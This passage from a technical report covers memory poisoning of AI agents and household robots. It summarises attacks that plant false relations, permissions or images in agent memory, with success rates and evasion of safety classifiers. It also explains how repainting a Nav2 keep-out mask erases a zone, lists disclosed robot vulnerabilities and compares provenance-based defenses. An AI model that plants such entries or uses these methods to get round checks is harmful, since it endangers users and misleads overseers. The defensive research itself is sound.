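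The researchers ran 113 poisoning trials on Mem0, one of the memory systems that Shen and colleagues also tested. In each trial, the memory received 20 background interactions, one harmless interaction about the target entity, and the attacker's message. Acting as a different user, the researchers then gave the agent five related questions or tasks, 565 in total. An attack counted as successful if the answer matched the attacker's target. In tasks with tools, the agent also had to call the tool with the attacker's chosen value.

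The attack succeeded in an average of 93.8% of cases across medical questions, shopping and tool use. The software extracted and merged the false relation in 95.8% of cases and retrieved it in 94.8%, so few attacks failed after the merge. A plain false statement succeeded in 28.9% of cases. The agents still handled 97.3% of unrelated requests correctly, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so an ordinary performance check would probably not reveal the poisoning.

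The attack also worked outside Mem0, succeeding in 80.0% of cases on Graphiti in a smaller test with tools. In another small test, rephrasing the attacker's message before storage left the average success rate unchanged at 91.3%, because the rephrased text usually contained the same relation.

However, the attacker had to guess what another user would later ask and which entity the question would involve. The memories were also small, with 20 to 40 background interactions. The false relation might face more competition in a household graph that had accumulated months of true relations about the same bottle.

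Better handling of contradictions would help. When Zang and colleagues added a step that detects and consolidates conflicting memories, the success rate of their own attack fell from 67–73% to 41–48%. They did not test this step against ShadowMerge, which relies on conflicts more directly.

### Later requests and the passage of time

A stored entry usually matters only when a later request is about the same subject. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied "sleeper" poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The attacker controls part of the document but has no access to the memory or to later conversations.

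The team tested whether false memories would be stored, using 700 pairs of documents and false memories. When the language model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, 24 of 25 attempts succeeded with each assistant, but the team had selected attacks that had already worked.

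To test retrieval and use, the researchers placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions, in which a separate model selected which memories to show the assistant. It selected the false memory in 90% to 98% of cases when the new request was on a related topic, depending on the assistant and the type of memory, and in 3% to 18% when the request was on another topic.

Retrieved memories often changed what an agent did. When the attack had passed the first stages and the memory had been retrieved, agents acted as the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of related tasks with tools. Success rates for the whole chain ranged across models from 3.0% to 66.0% in related tasks with tools and from 41.0% to 73.9% in related conversations. They never exceeded 5.0% for unrelated requests.

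Even a low rate can matter to a robot that performs many tasks. If a false entry had an independent 5% chance of causing harm in each task, the chance of at least one harmful result in 50 tasks would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real tasks are not independent, though, and an agent that ignores an entry once may keep ignoring it. Pulipaka and colleagues did not follow individual memories through that many tasks, so their results cannot show which pattern is more common.

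Zang and colleagues came closer to testing long-term persistence. They used a memory system that gives older entries less weight and added memories from 100 later sessions. The attack still succeeded in 57% to 66% of cases when the new memories were about other topics, and in 49% to 59% when they were about the same topic. A hundred sessions could represent weeks of household use, but they measured persistence only in sessions.

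### Pictures as false memories

Some agents also store images. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) made pixel changes too small for a person to notice in images that a user shares. Their attacker could not change any text and had no access to the agent's model or memory. They tested the attack on five memory systems that store images together with conversations.

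"Memory poisoning" here means that the altered image replaced one the user had already discussed. The attack succeeded if the agent's answer to a later question resembled the attacker's target image, which happened in 61.6% of cases on average. In "memory injection", the altered image arrived with a new topic, so no earlier text could contradict it. This attack succeeded if the answer contained the false claim, and the reported average success rate was 58.4%. The rates for the five systems ranged from 37.5% to 81.3%, and all of them could have come from tests with only 16 questions per system.

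The 61.6% success rate also needs caution because it probably reflects how often the systems retrieved the altered image better than how often they used it. In all five systems, the success rate was almost exactly 89% of the retrieval rate, although retrieval ranged from 41.9% to 91.7%. That ratio would likely vary more if the measure depended on the agents' answers. Correct answers fell by only about 17%, partly because the surrounding text often contained the answer.

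This attack would be difficult to carry out on a robot from inside the room because the attacker has to alter the digital image, for example with malicious software between the camera and the memory. When the robot returns to the same shelf, it takes a new picture without the alteration, unless the attacker can tamper with that one too. A printed sticker requires no access to the robot's software and remains visible to the camera. In a test with a smaller model, blurring the images reduced injection success from 35.9% to 15.6% on average, so ordinary image processing might also weaken the attack.

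### Rules and graphs are the closest match

The results for software agents apply most directly to a robot's stored rules. A false permission from Anna would have to pass through the same stages as a false memory about a user, although a selection step like the one Wu and colleagues describe might often fail to retrieve the permission.

Several people speak to the same household robot, and a visitor may be able to give it instructions. Unless the robot distinguishes between speakers and checks what authority each one has, that visitor has roughly the same access as the attacker in ShadowMerge, who is an ordinary user. If the robot also reads Anna's email, an attacker could try to plant a false permission without entering the house.

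Scene graphs resemble graph memories in structure, but robots usually build theirs differently from software agents. Mem0 extracts a relation from a single message, while a robot usually combines many camera views, so accurate views can outweigh a false one. This helps the defender as long as most of the views haven't been tampered with.

The ShadowMerge result is more relevant to facts the robot learns from people, because a camera often cannot establish them. If someone says that the bottle under the sink contains dish soap, the robot may have no second observation to check the claim against. If the graph stores both "drain cleaner" and "dish soap", the planner would have to choose between them.

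### A map works differently

A software agent's text memory usually returns entries that resemble the current request, whereas a robot's map returns whatever is stored for the places along its route. If the map wrongly marks the landing at the top of the cellar stairs as hazard-free, the error can affect any task that takes the robot past that landing, whether it is fetching laundry or a mug.

This helps an attacker, who no longer has to predict the wording or topic of a future request. The steep drop that Pulipaka and colleagues found for unrelated requests would not protect the landing. A map is more like HERMES's memory, but that memory is always in the prompt, while the robot reads the relevant part of the map whenever it plans a route there.

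The same arrangement also limits the attacker, because a false entry about the landing has no effect on tasks that stay in the kitchen. To plant the entry through the camera, the attacker has to produce false readings of that particular place, and a map that accumulates observations may already contain many true ones. An attacker with software access avoids both difficulties. Dangerous places are few and easy to list, so a designer could require stronger evidence before the robot clears a staircase than before it moves a mug.

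A false hazard-free zone is therefore probably harder to write into memory and consolidate than a false note in a software agent, but it is easier to retrieve. The 93.8% from ShadowMerge does not carry over to such a zone, because it depends on how well an attacker can get a relation into a graph through language.

A robot can also check its stored map against what it sees. If the map puts a mug on the wrong table, the robot may discover the error as soon as it arrives. Software agents can sometimes check a memory by rereading the original document, but many of the false memories in these experiments concerned the user's preferences, for which the agent had no independent evidence. New observations help the defender most with visible objects in places the robot often visits.

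It can help an attacker too. A misleading sticker that stays in the room may produce new false readings every time the robot passes. In HERMES, repetition was the most successful way to get a false claim into memory, with an 85.17% success rate. A robot that counts each frame of the same sticker as separate evidence could supply that repetition itself.

Physical conditions also help the defender, since an unreachable object or a failed step can stop a plan corrupted by poisoning, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' simulations. They give little protection at the landing, where one wrong movement is enough to cause harm.

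In many of the experiments here, the result was a wrong answer or recommendation that a user could still have questioned. Anna would not have that chance if she were in another room when the robot reached the landing, where only its live sensors could still stop it. Software agents can also cause damage without a person's approval when they use tools.

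## Who can change the stored maps and zones of robots in use

On many commercial robots, a user draws zones on the stored map, and anyone who gains that user's access can redraw them. Many robot vacuums, for example, keep a floor plan between runs and let the owner mark no-go zones in a phone app.

*Costmap Filters*, documentation from the commercial robot maker PAL Robotics, lists both keep-out zones and speed zones in a robot's configuration. A zone can also switch equipment on and off. The forum announcement *[Nav2] New Binary Costmap Filter* gives the example of turning a robot's cameras off in bathrooms and shows this on a map of a hospital. If someone deleted such a zone, the robot would film people in the bathroom, which would invade their privacy but not injure them.

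### A keep-out zone in Nav2

Nav2 is open-source navigation software for robots that run ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. It stores keep-out zones in an image called a mask. According to Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, the operator makes the mask by copying the image file of the robot's map and painting the forbidden areas black in an ordinary image editor. A short text file gives the mask's resolution and position on the main map.

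A program called Map Server reads both files and gives each cell a value from 0 (free) to 100 (blocked), or −1 for unknown. In the default mode, it first calculates how dark each pixel is:

darkness = 100% − lightness

A cell is blocked if its pixel's darkness reaches an upper threshold, free if it is no higher than a lower threshold, and unknown in between. Another mode turns intermediate shades into values between 0 and 100. With invented thresholds of 20% and 65%, a pixel that is 50% dark would get (50 − 20)/(65 − 20) × 100, or about 67. The robot may enter such a cell, but its planner favors leaving the area, more strongly at higher values.

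The keep-out filter then copies these values into the robot's costmaps, which are grids that rate how strongly the robot should avoid each cell. The robot plans its route on the global costmap and steers on the local one. For most cases, Nav2 recommends using the filter in both. If the filter is only in the global costmap, the route avoids the zone, but nothing in the local costmap keeps the robot out if it strays. The robot may plan a route through the zone and then stop short of it if the filter is only in the local costmap.

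Suppose Anna's robot uses Nav2 and the landing at the top of the cellar stairs is black in the mask. If somebody repaints it white, Map Server gives those cells the value 0, and the zone disappears from both costmaps. Both read the same mask, so neither provides a check on the other. Nav2's sample configuration also includes layers for obstacles that the sensors detect, and these would still work. But a sensor pointed straight ahead may detect nothing at the top of the stairs, which is a good reason to draw a zone there.

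The tutorial describes no field for who drew a zone, when they drew it or how long it should apply. After the repainting, the landing would look the same as a place where nobody had ever drawn a zone. Signed records of edits could help tell the two apart.

Honest mistakes can have similar effects. A wrong position in the text file shifts every zone, and one setting reverses the meaning of black and white. The tutorial also suggests reusing a single mask for hotel rooms of the same shape, so one bad edit to that mask would affect all of them.

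The Nav2 tutorial also describes masks for warehouses that forbid everything except marked lanes. If a lane disappears from such a mask, the robot loses a route but does not gain access to a dangerous place, so accidental data loss would be much safer than with a mask that marks only forbidden areas. An attacker could still add a lane. Somebody also has to mark every place the robot may go, which is easier in a warehouse than in a home where people move the furniture.

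### Editing while the robot runs

Operators do not need an image editor. PAL Robotics' *map_mask_server* describes manual editing as the standard method and offers a purpose-built interface instead. The forum post *Nav2 virtual layer plugin* presents an add-on that can add, remove, clear or restore zones while the robot is driving, and the robot responds immediately.

Where zones overlap in this add-on, the higher cost applies, so adding a permissive zone on top of a strict one has no effect. An attacker would have to remove the strict zone instead. A designer could therefore let any household member add a restriction but require Anna's approval to remove one.

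Adding a zone can still cause trouble if the robot is already inside it, a problem that also came up with CORE's guarantee. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* describes an option that replaces the impassable cells with passable but heavily penalized ones, so that the robot can drive out and its planner strongly favors doing so. Without this option, which is off by default, a robot might be unable to plan a way out of a zone just drawn around it.

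These documents explain how to edit zones but not who should be allowed to. Who can edit them depends on each installation's passwords, file permissions and network settings, and several manufacturers have had serious weaknesses in these controls.

### Disclosed weaknesses

A central server controls Aethon's TUG robots in hospitals. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes flaws in all versions of the server software before Version 24. The flaws let an outsider without a password create administrator accounts, delete or modify existing users, and take control of the robots. HC3's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022) passed the warning on to the health sector that April. Aethon checked that every site had active firewalls and the new version installed, and CISA knew of no public exploit for these flaws.

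An older case involves vehicles from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which are used in factories, hospitals and transport. According to CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an attacker on a robot's network could take control of it because its ROS components did not check who was connecting. *CVE-2020-10270* (2020), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that even an unskilled attacker could have used the normal control dashboard, because its default credentials were widely known.

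Vulners' *CVE-2020-10274 RVD#2556* describes a related flaw that could let unauthorized attackers copy data, such as indoor maps, from the robot. CERT.dk's *CVE-2020-10274 (GCVE-0-2020-10274)* (2020) dates the disclosure to June 2020 and lists the MiR100 with software up to version 2.8.1.1 as affected. Copying a map does not change it, but the copy would show an attacker which entries are worth falsifying.

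Another MiR weakness allowed someone with physical access to the robot to manipulate or copy the contents of its hard drive if the installer had left a certain startup option on. CISA rated the possible damage to data integrity as low. MiR advised customers to install the latest software and change the default credentials. The advisory covers software versions before 2.10.2.1, but each installer has to decide how to set the startup option.

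Robots that MiR shipped before June 2020 also had default passwords on the safety controller, a separate computer that handles functions such as the emergency stop. An attacker on the robot's internal network could effectively disable the emergency stop. If the robot's map were also poisoned, this would remove one of the last protections that do not depend on the map.

The most recent cases involve Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that Unitree robots cannot distinguish the company's firmware updates from altered ones, so an altered update could replace a robot's entire operating system. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that every Unitree product current as of 26 February 2026 appears to be affected. At that time, no one had publicly documented a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. AHA! had not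 notified Unitree, citing past hostility to such reports. Its disclosure lists no fix but suggests that Unitree sign its updates.

*CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a separate flaw in some firmware versions of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Without logging in, an attacker on a nearby network could make the robot save the attacker's code to its disk.

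The table separates what the records report about maps from what the access they describe would probably allow.

| Robot | What the records report about stored maps or zones | What the access might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Aethon TUG | Nothing | Changing them, if administrators can edit them |
| MiR | Outsiders could read indoor maps | Changing them through the dashboard, or on the drive with physical access |
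| Unitree, altered firmware | Nothing | Changing anything the robot stores, once the firmware is installed |
| Unitree Go2, network flaw | Nothing | Changing them, if the saved code runs and can reach the files |

The records therefore document only the reading of maps, and none describes anyone editing a zone. The entries in the right-hand column are still plausible, since full control of a robot usually includes control of its files.

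An attacker with that much control could simply drive the robot into something. Editing the map makes more sense for someone who has access only briefly or wants the harm to happen later. The edit could also remain after a software update. Installing Version 24 on a TUG server would close the known flaws, but it would not necessarily undo a zone change an attacker had already made. Somebody would have to compare the zones with a clean copy to find it.

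### What the EU Machinery Regulation covers

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to protect some of this data. In January 2026, several industry associations jointly asked for more time in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, industry wanted the date moved to 11 December 2027 to match the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August, still gives 20 January 2027.

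Under the central requirement, "protection against corruption", manufacturers must identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration.

The provisions do not name stored maps or zones, so whether they are covered probably depends on what a robot uses them for. If a warehouse robot relies on a stored zone to stay away from a loading dock, its safety depends on that data, and the requirement should cover it. If the robot has a certified sensor for drops and uses the zone only to plan shorter routes, the manufacturer could argue that the zone is not critical.

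Rules are easier to classify under the regulation, which prohibits changes to "settings or rules" by the machine itself or its operators, including while it learns, if those changes could lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Together, these provisions seem to cover a robot that learns a false permission from a visitor, at least if following the permission is dangerous. They could be hard to meet for a constraint memory that grows during use, because the manufacturer would have to prevent dangerous additions that nobody has thought of yet.

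The regulation's duty to collect evidence covers some attacks more clearly than others. Replacing a robot's firmware is clearly an intervention in its software, and repainting a Nav2 mask is arguably a change to its configuration. Placing a sticker that causes a false label is neither, so the required evidence might not show an attack made through the camera.

Autonomous mobile machines must also work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it. The regulation defines a guard as a physical barrier, so a line on a stored map is not one. Most warehouse robots would therefore keep some protection even with a poisoned map. But it is unclear whether the drop at the top of a staircase counts as an "obstacle".

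Anna's robot may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum would normally be excluded, but a robot that carries boxes with an arm is harder to classify. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market before 20 January 2027 in line with the old directive can also stay on sale, so many robots without the new protections will remain in use for years.

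The level of protection that counts as "adequate" is also unsettled. IBF Solutions reports delays to prEN 50742, the draft standard meant to help manufacturers meet the corruption requirement. Further rules will follow for machines in which AI performs a safety function. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

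### No confirmed attack, and why that is weak evidence

None of these advisories and records confirms an attack that poisoned the stored scene or rules of a robot in use. Such a case would be more likely to appear in other sources, because these documents describe flaws that researchers reported and contain little about what happened at individual sites.

Even a complete collection of incident reports could miss these attacks. If a hospital robot drives into a closed corridor weeks after an attacker deleted the zone that kept it out, the technician will probably find the zone missing, redraw it and log a mapping fault. Missing zones usually are mapping faults, since maps go out of date and people make editing mistakes. But the repair overwrites the altered map data, and if the system keeps no record of who changed the zone, nobody can investigate later.

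Suppose each attack has a probability d of being recognized and made public, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no report after n attacks is then

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each attack had a 2% chance of being publicly reported (an invented value for d), the chance that none of 20 attacks would be reported is 67%. If d were 50%, that chance would be about one in a million. The lack of reports therefore means little until somebody knows how often operators recognize such attacks. It also isn't evidence that attacks are happening, and ordinary mapping faults are surely far more common.

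Reporting duties in the EU are also very new. Those under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Makers of industrial machines with remote control or monitoring must report serious security incidents to the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning about them and send details within 72 hours, according to *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje* in the Croatian business magazine Lider. This should bring more break-ins to light, but it will help less with detecting poisoned maps as long as the technician who redraws a missing zone has no reason to call the manufacturer.

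## Recording where each stored entry came from

A provenance record can help a technician investigate a missing zone, and it could also prevent harm if the robot's software checks it before relying on an entry. The measured results so far come from software agents, so the household version below is a design that borrows their rules.

### The record for one node and one rule

Suppose Anna's robot photographs the bottle under the sink and labels it as drain cleaner in a new scene graph node. Before the node enters the store, a separate component attaches the provenance record. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this component a monitor. It determines an entry's origin from the channel that delivered it, such as a user's authenticated prompt, and never from the entry's content, so putting Anna's name on a forged note does not change the note's recorded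 origin.

The monitor first records the source, the sensor, the time and the camera's position. It then links the node to its parents, the images and earlier entries the software used to create it. Finally, it looks up how much authority the source has and who may revoke the entry. The monitor follows the same steps for Anna's permission to stack boxes in the hall, but records the speaker instead of a sensor.

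| Field | Node: bottle of drain cleaner | Rule: boxes may stand in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Perception software | Anna |
| Sensor or speaker | Depth camera | Anna's voice, confirmed in her phone app |
| Time | Monday, 10:14 | Tuesday, 18:30 |
| Viewpoint | Camera position and direction | Not applicable |
| Parent entries | Three images from Monday | None |
| Authority | May guide a search, may not lift a restriction | May permit and forbid |
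| Who may revoke it | Anna, her father, or the robot after a new inspection | Anna or her father |

The images let a person check later whether the camera saw a bottle or a sticker. The viewpoint shows whether several images came from the same spot and so probably share the same glare or misleading sign. For the rule, the speaker is the hardest field to fill in correctly, because a visitor could play a recording of Anna's voice. The example therefore also requires her phone.

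*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists six things to know about each stored item: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. The table covers most of these, but scope would need another row, because Anna may have meant only the hall outside her father's room, and only while he was in hospital.

### Easy to restrict, hard to permit

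A planner or safety filter can use the record only if the robot has rules about authority. In a simple version, visitors and any text the camera reads have level 0, the robot's own sensors have level 1, and Anna and her father have level 2. A new entry e gets the authority

A(e) = min(A(w), A(p₁), …, A(pₙ))

where w is the person or component that wrote it and p₁ to pₙ are its parents. If the robot combines a visitor's remark with its own images into the summary "everything under the sink is for washing up", the summary has level 0. The wording may be the robot's own, but the visitor's remark is one of the parents.

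Any source may add a restriction, but a request q removes restriction r only if A(q) ≥ A(r). A visitor can therefore keep the robot off the landing by warning that it is slippery, but cannot cancel the zone Anna drew there by saying that it is safe. The safety filter computes its margin h from the distance to every zone that has not been validly revoked, so the visitor's assurance does not change the robot's commands.

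A drawback of the rule is that a visitor can block the bathroom or the hall. The robot should therefore show Anna new restrictions from low-authority sources so that she can remove them.

Some entries also lift a restriction without explicitly revoking it. In Brunke and colleagues' filter, changing an object's label from "laptop" to "tray" deletes a limit without any change to the rules. To prevent this, the software would have to derive the limits from both the old and new labels and treat any limit that disappears as a revocation. This takes extra language model queries, but only when a label changes.

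### A false policy that outlasts retraining

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a shared store that did not record where its entries came from. They built a reporting system in which one software agent retrieved company policies, a second summarized them, and a third wrote a report. The attacker could upload a single document that looked like a compliance policy but led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they were supposed to leave out.

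The team followed 14 of the more effective documents over 20 sessions with four language models. Within five sessions, the share of outputs without a forbidden identifier fell to an average of 19.3% of its initial level, and it was no higher after 20.

In the paper's detailed results, the safety classifier AprielGuard, which its developers trained on memory poisoning, flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian also flagged nothing. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and about 14% of the documents at upload. These results don't support the abstract's broader claim that four safety classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints. Checking content was still a poor defense because the documents contained little that looked hostile.

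The researchers also applied three automated methods for finding the cause of a failure to 64 cases in which the planted document had caused harm. One method identified the language model as the cause every time, another did so in half the cases, and the third gave an ambiguous result in all 64. An operator who trusted the first method would retrain the model and leave the document in the store. Similarly, replacing a robot's detector would leave a false label in its scene graph.

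Ahad and colleagues' main defense is a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits what it can influence. FIDES, an earlier system of this kind, kept its labels only within a session. In 101 of 110 test pairs, the label was gone by the next session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Their version saves the label "external" with the document. When an agent retrieves a document with this label, the software first removes any instructions about which data fields to include.

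This required two changes to the code and blocked 107 of the 110 attacks (97%), though results varied by subject and model. The defense blocked all 24 attacks in the financial tests and 13 of 15 on health records with two of the models. With two others, the team reports failures on health records even though the labels were intact, because the models had picked up the use of patient identifiers from earlier outputs in memory.

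Ahad and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can reword the instructions so that the software doesn't recognize them, and that an agent can summarize an external document in a note that the store then labels as internal.

Removing instructions would also do little to protect a robot from false facts. A false entry such as "The bottle contains dish soap" has no instruction to remove. The source label would have to limit what the robot may do with the statement and stay attached when the statement is summarized.

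### Authority that a summary cannot raise

Louck's design addresses both problems. It covers three ways an untrusted entry can come to look trustworthy, a process Louck calls laundering. The agent may paraphrase the entry in its own notes, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may plant several copies to imitate agreement. Under Louck's rule, a summary is trusted only as much as its least trusted source, a tool's output is trusted no more than its input, and extra copies of an untrusted claim don't raise its trust level.

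Untrusted entries may still appear in answers. They may determine a payment, a settings change or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources support the value, or if the user approves that exact action. Each approval works only once, so an attacker cannot reuse it for another action.

Louck compared this design with other kinds of defense on eight language models, and the table shows the results as percentages. "Laundered" is the average for the three methods, and the last column shows how often the system allowed legitimate actions that had enough trusted support.

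| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Following links between entries | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Authority tied to origin | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The zeros follow almost directly from the rule, because the benchmark gave every item its correct origin and the rule blocks any consequential action that depends on an untrusted item without support. The experiment shows that the rule works when the labels are right, but it does not measure how often a real system would get them wrong. Louck represented the competing defenses by short decision rules modelled on published systems, so the other rows describe types of defense rather than particular products.

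A test with Mem0, the memory system from earlier experiments, is closer to real use because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defense and in none with it. The monitor kept its own record of where each entry came from, so Mem0's rewriting did not erase that information.

The check takes 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for asking a language model to judge the content. The larger drawback is that the system asked the user to confirm every legitimate action that rested on an untrusted source without support, rather than carrying it out automatically. In another experiment, when trusted sources could no longer support untrusted entries, the share of completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%, although attacks still failed.

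This problem would be worse for household robots, because Louck's scheme treats anything that comes from vision as untrusted until other sources support it. That would include nearly the whole map, and a robot that needed two more sources before fetching each mug would be useless. Louck suggests requiring more sources for actions that are hard to undo. Anna's robot could then look for a mug based on a camera label alone, but would need other evidence or her approval before clearing the landing.

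Designers must also decide what to do with entries that have no clear record of where they came from, such as a map made before the robot had a monitor. On three models, Louck compared two policies for systems that follow links between entries. When the systems trusted unclear entries, 78% of the attacks made through summaries succeeded. Refusing unclear entries stopped those attacks, but it blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history, and 74% of the attacks made through trusted tools still succeeded. An old household map would therefore need a gradual transition, perhaps with its restrictions left in force while Anna is asked to confirm its hazard-free zones.

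### When robots share a map

If a second robot in the bungalow started with the first one's map, the first robot's mistakes would become premises for the second.

Abaza, Staicu and Doicin (2026), in *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots*, describe two physical robots that share learned destinations. The system can promote a link between a request and a place once the request has occurred at least three times, led to the same destination at least 80% of the time, and had its destination chosen by a vision-language model at least once. After someone installs the shared file on the other robot, that robot can answer a similar request without the model.

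Abaza and colleagues warn that a repeated output is stable but not necessarily correct. In a test with 28 held-out instructions, one of the five decisions that bypassed the model was wrong. They demonstrated the transfer to the second robot with only a single link and did not study attacks. However, a misleading sign that stays on the wall could easily produce three identical errors. The second robot would then skip the step in which a model processes the current image, although the system has a separate check after arrival.

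*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a defense designed for groups of software agents with private and shared memories. It checks an entry when an agent writes or retrieves it, when it moves from a private store to the shared one, and when another agent reuses it. A fixed formula combines eight warning signs into a risk score between 0 and 1. Origin and history account for 44% of the weight, and an entry with an untrusted parent inherits part of the parent's risk.

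Sharing an entry has stricter requirements than using it privately. An entry from an external source can score 0.85 for origin, which adds 0.24 × 0.85, or about 0.20, to the total. That alone is well below the retrieval limit of 0.48, so the agent may still use the entry privately, but the entry cannot move to the shared store while it is marked as external.

On a set of app-related tasks, the full defense kept 88.4% of the group's results correct, compared with 65.0% when the software checked entries only at retrieval. The rate at which agents' outputs used a poisoned entry and failed the task fell from 21.6% to 0.1%. In a test with long user histories, removing the check on sharing did more damage than removing any other check, raising this rate from 0.9% to 14.5%. Without an attack, the defense changed the percentage of correct results by −1.5 to +7.0 points, depending on the task and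 model.

The defense performed much worse in other tests. In one combination of tool tasks and model, 56.1% of outputs still used a poisoned entry and failed, compared with 32.3% under PIGuard, a filter that inspects retrieved text. In a larger test with 50 agents, the defense lowered the share only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

The best results also depended on feedback that a household could not supply. After each task, the benchmark checked the system's result against an answer key and returned whether it was correct. When Xiong and colleagues removed this feedback in the app tasks, correct results fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. A household robot would have to judge success for itself, which could help an attacker. Trust in an entry rises by 0.03 after each success, so a false entry permitting stacked boxes would gain trust every evening that Anna's father did not trip.

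Shared maps also need protection against circular confirmation. If the second robot copies an entry and later sends it back, the first robot must not count the copy as a new observation. Parent links prevent this because both versions trace back to the same image. Louck leaves sharing between agents out of scope, and MAPLE-Guard's history measure counts source types instead of individual ancestors, so neither evaluation tested this case.

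### A true record of a false entry

An entry can be false even when its origin is recorded correctly. When a sticker deceives the robot, as in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation, the record correctly lists the robot's own camera as the source, along with the true time and viewpoint. An attacker who takes over the perception software can write false entries under that software's name. Louck assumes that the monitor identifies every channel correctly, and Xiong and colleagues assume that nobody forges the records, so neither defense would recognize these entries as false.

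The objection is stronger for labels than for permissions. A permission to stack boxes is valid because Anna gave it and has not withdrawn it, so knowing its origin and current status mostly settles whether it is valid. But what a bottle contains doesn't depend on who reported it, so the source of a "drain cleaner" label is only evidence that the label is correct. Provenance is therefore a good defense against a visitor's false permission but a weak one against a misread label.

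Recording where each entry came from can still limit the damage from the label. If Anna has told the robot never to use the bottle under the sink, a camera reading of "dish soap" isn't enough to cancel her rule. But if nobody made a rule before the sticker appeared, there is no restriction to protect. A cautious designer could require a person's approval before the robot uses any liquid on a child's cup, regardless of how the liquid is labeled.

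Provenance also lets a monitor require support from several independent sources for an action. Louck tested this by assuming that an attacker controlled some of the trusted sources. When an action needed support from two sources, no attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to zero. When two compromised sources shared a supplier, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor counted them separately, and none did if it counted them as one.

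Louck regards sources as independent if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. These conditions are not enough for a robot. Four hundred images of one sticker count as one piece of evidence, and a second robot with the same detector will probably misread the same word. A depth sensor is not affected by print but cannot tell soap from drain cleaner, so Anna may be the only independent source in the house for what a bottle contains. If the robot asks her too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.

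### Withdrawing an entry and what followed from it

Once Anna finds the sticker, the software can follow the parent links forward from the false label and suspend the entries that came from it. These may include a summary that nothing under the sink is dangerous, and a saved procedure for washing cups that was based on that summary. The software should then rebuild any suspended entry that also has sound parents, since the summary may contain correct facts about the sponges. Restrictions that came from the false label should stay in force until someone has checked them, because removing a valid restriction would be worse than keeping a mistaken one for a day.

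In Shen and colleagues' revocation experiment, the software could have withdrawn both the revoked policy and the saved decisions based on it if each decision had been linked to that policy. Ding and colleagues include passing changes on to dependent entries in this way among five properties that lasting memory should preserve. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers paid more attention to collecting and retrieving information than to repairing or removing it.

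Parent links can be incomplete because a language model may combine fragments from several entries while it reasons, and no component records that it used them. Louck lists this as an open problem.

Ahad and colleagues' tracing method can search for the entry that caused the harm when nobody knows which one it was. The method removes one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the harm disappears. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. With N entries and K repetitions of each run, the search can take up to (N + 1) × K runs, so a store of 1,000 entries could need 5,005 runs at five repetitions each. Anna's robot would have to do this by replanning on copies of its memory, without moving. If either of two false entries is enough to cause the harm, the harm remains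 when only one is removed, and the search would have to try combinations.

The records need protection from an attacker who wants to hide a change. Louck's monitor writes its decisions to a log in which each item includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous item, so editing an old item breaks the chain of hashes. Someone with full control of the robot could rebuild the chain, so the latest hash should also be kept on another device. The log had no effect on attack success in Louck's tests, because it is meant to help people investigate afterwards.

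Correcting the store also doesn't undo the robot's physical actions. If the robot left boxes in the hall because of a false permission, they will still be there after the software withdraws that permission. The record of completed tasks should therefore link each action to the stored entries that led to it, so that the robot can tell Anna which boxes to move, or move them itself before her father gets up.

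## Letting stored constraints expire

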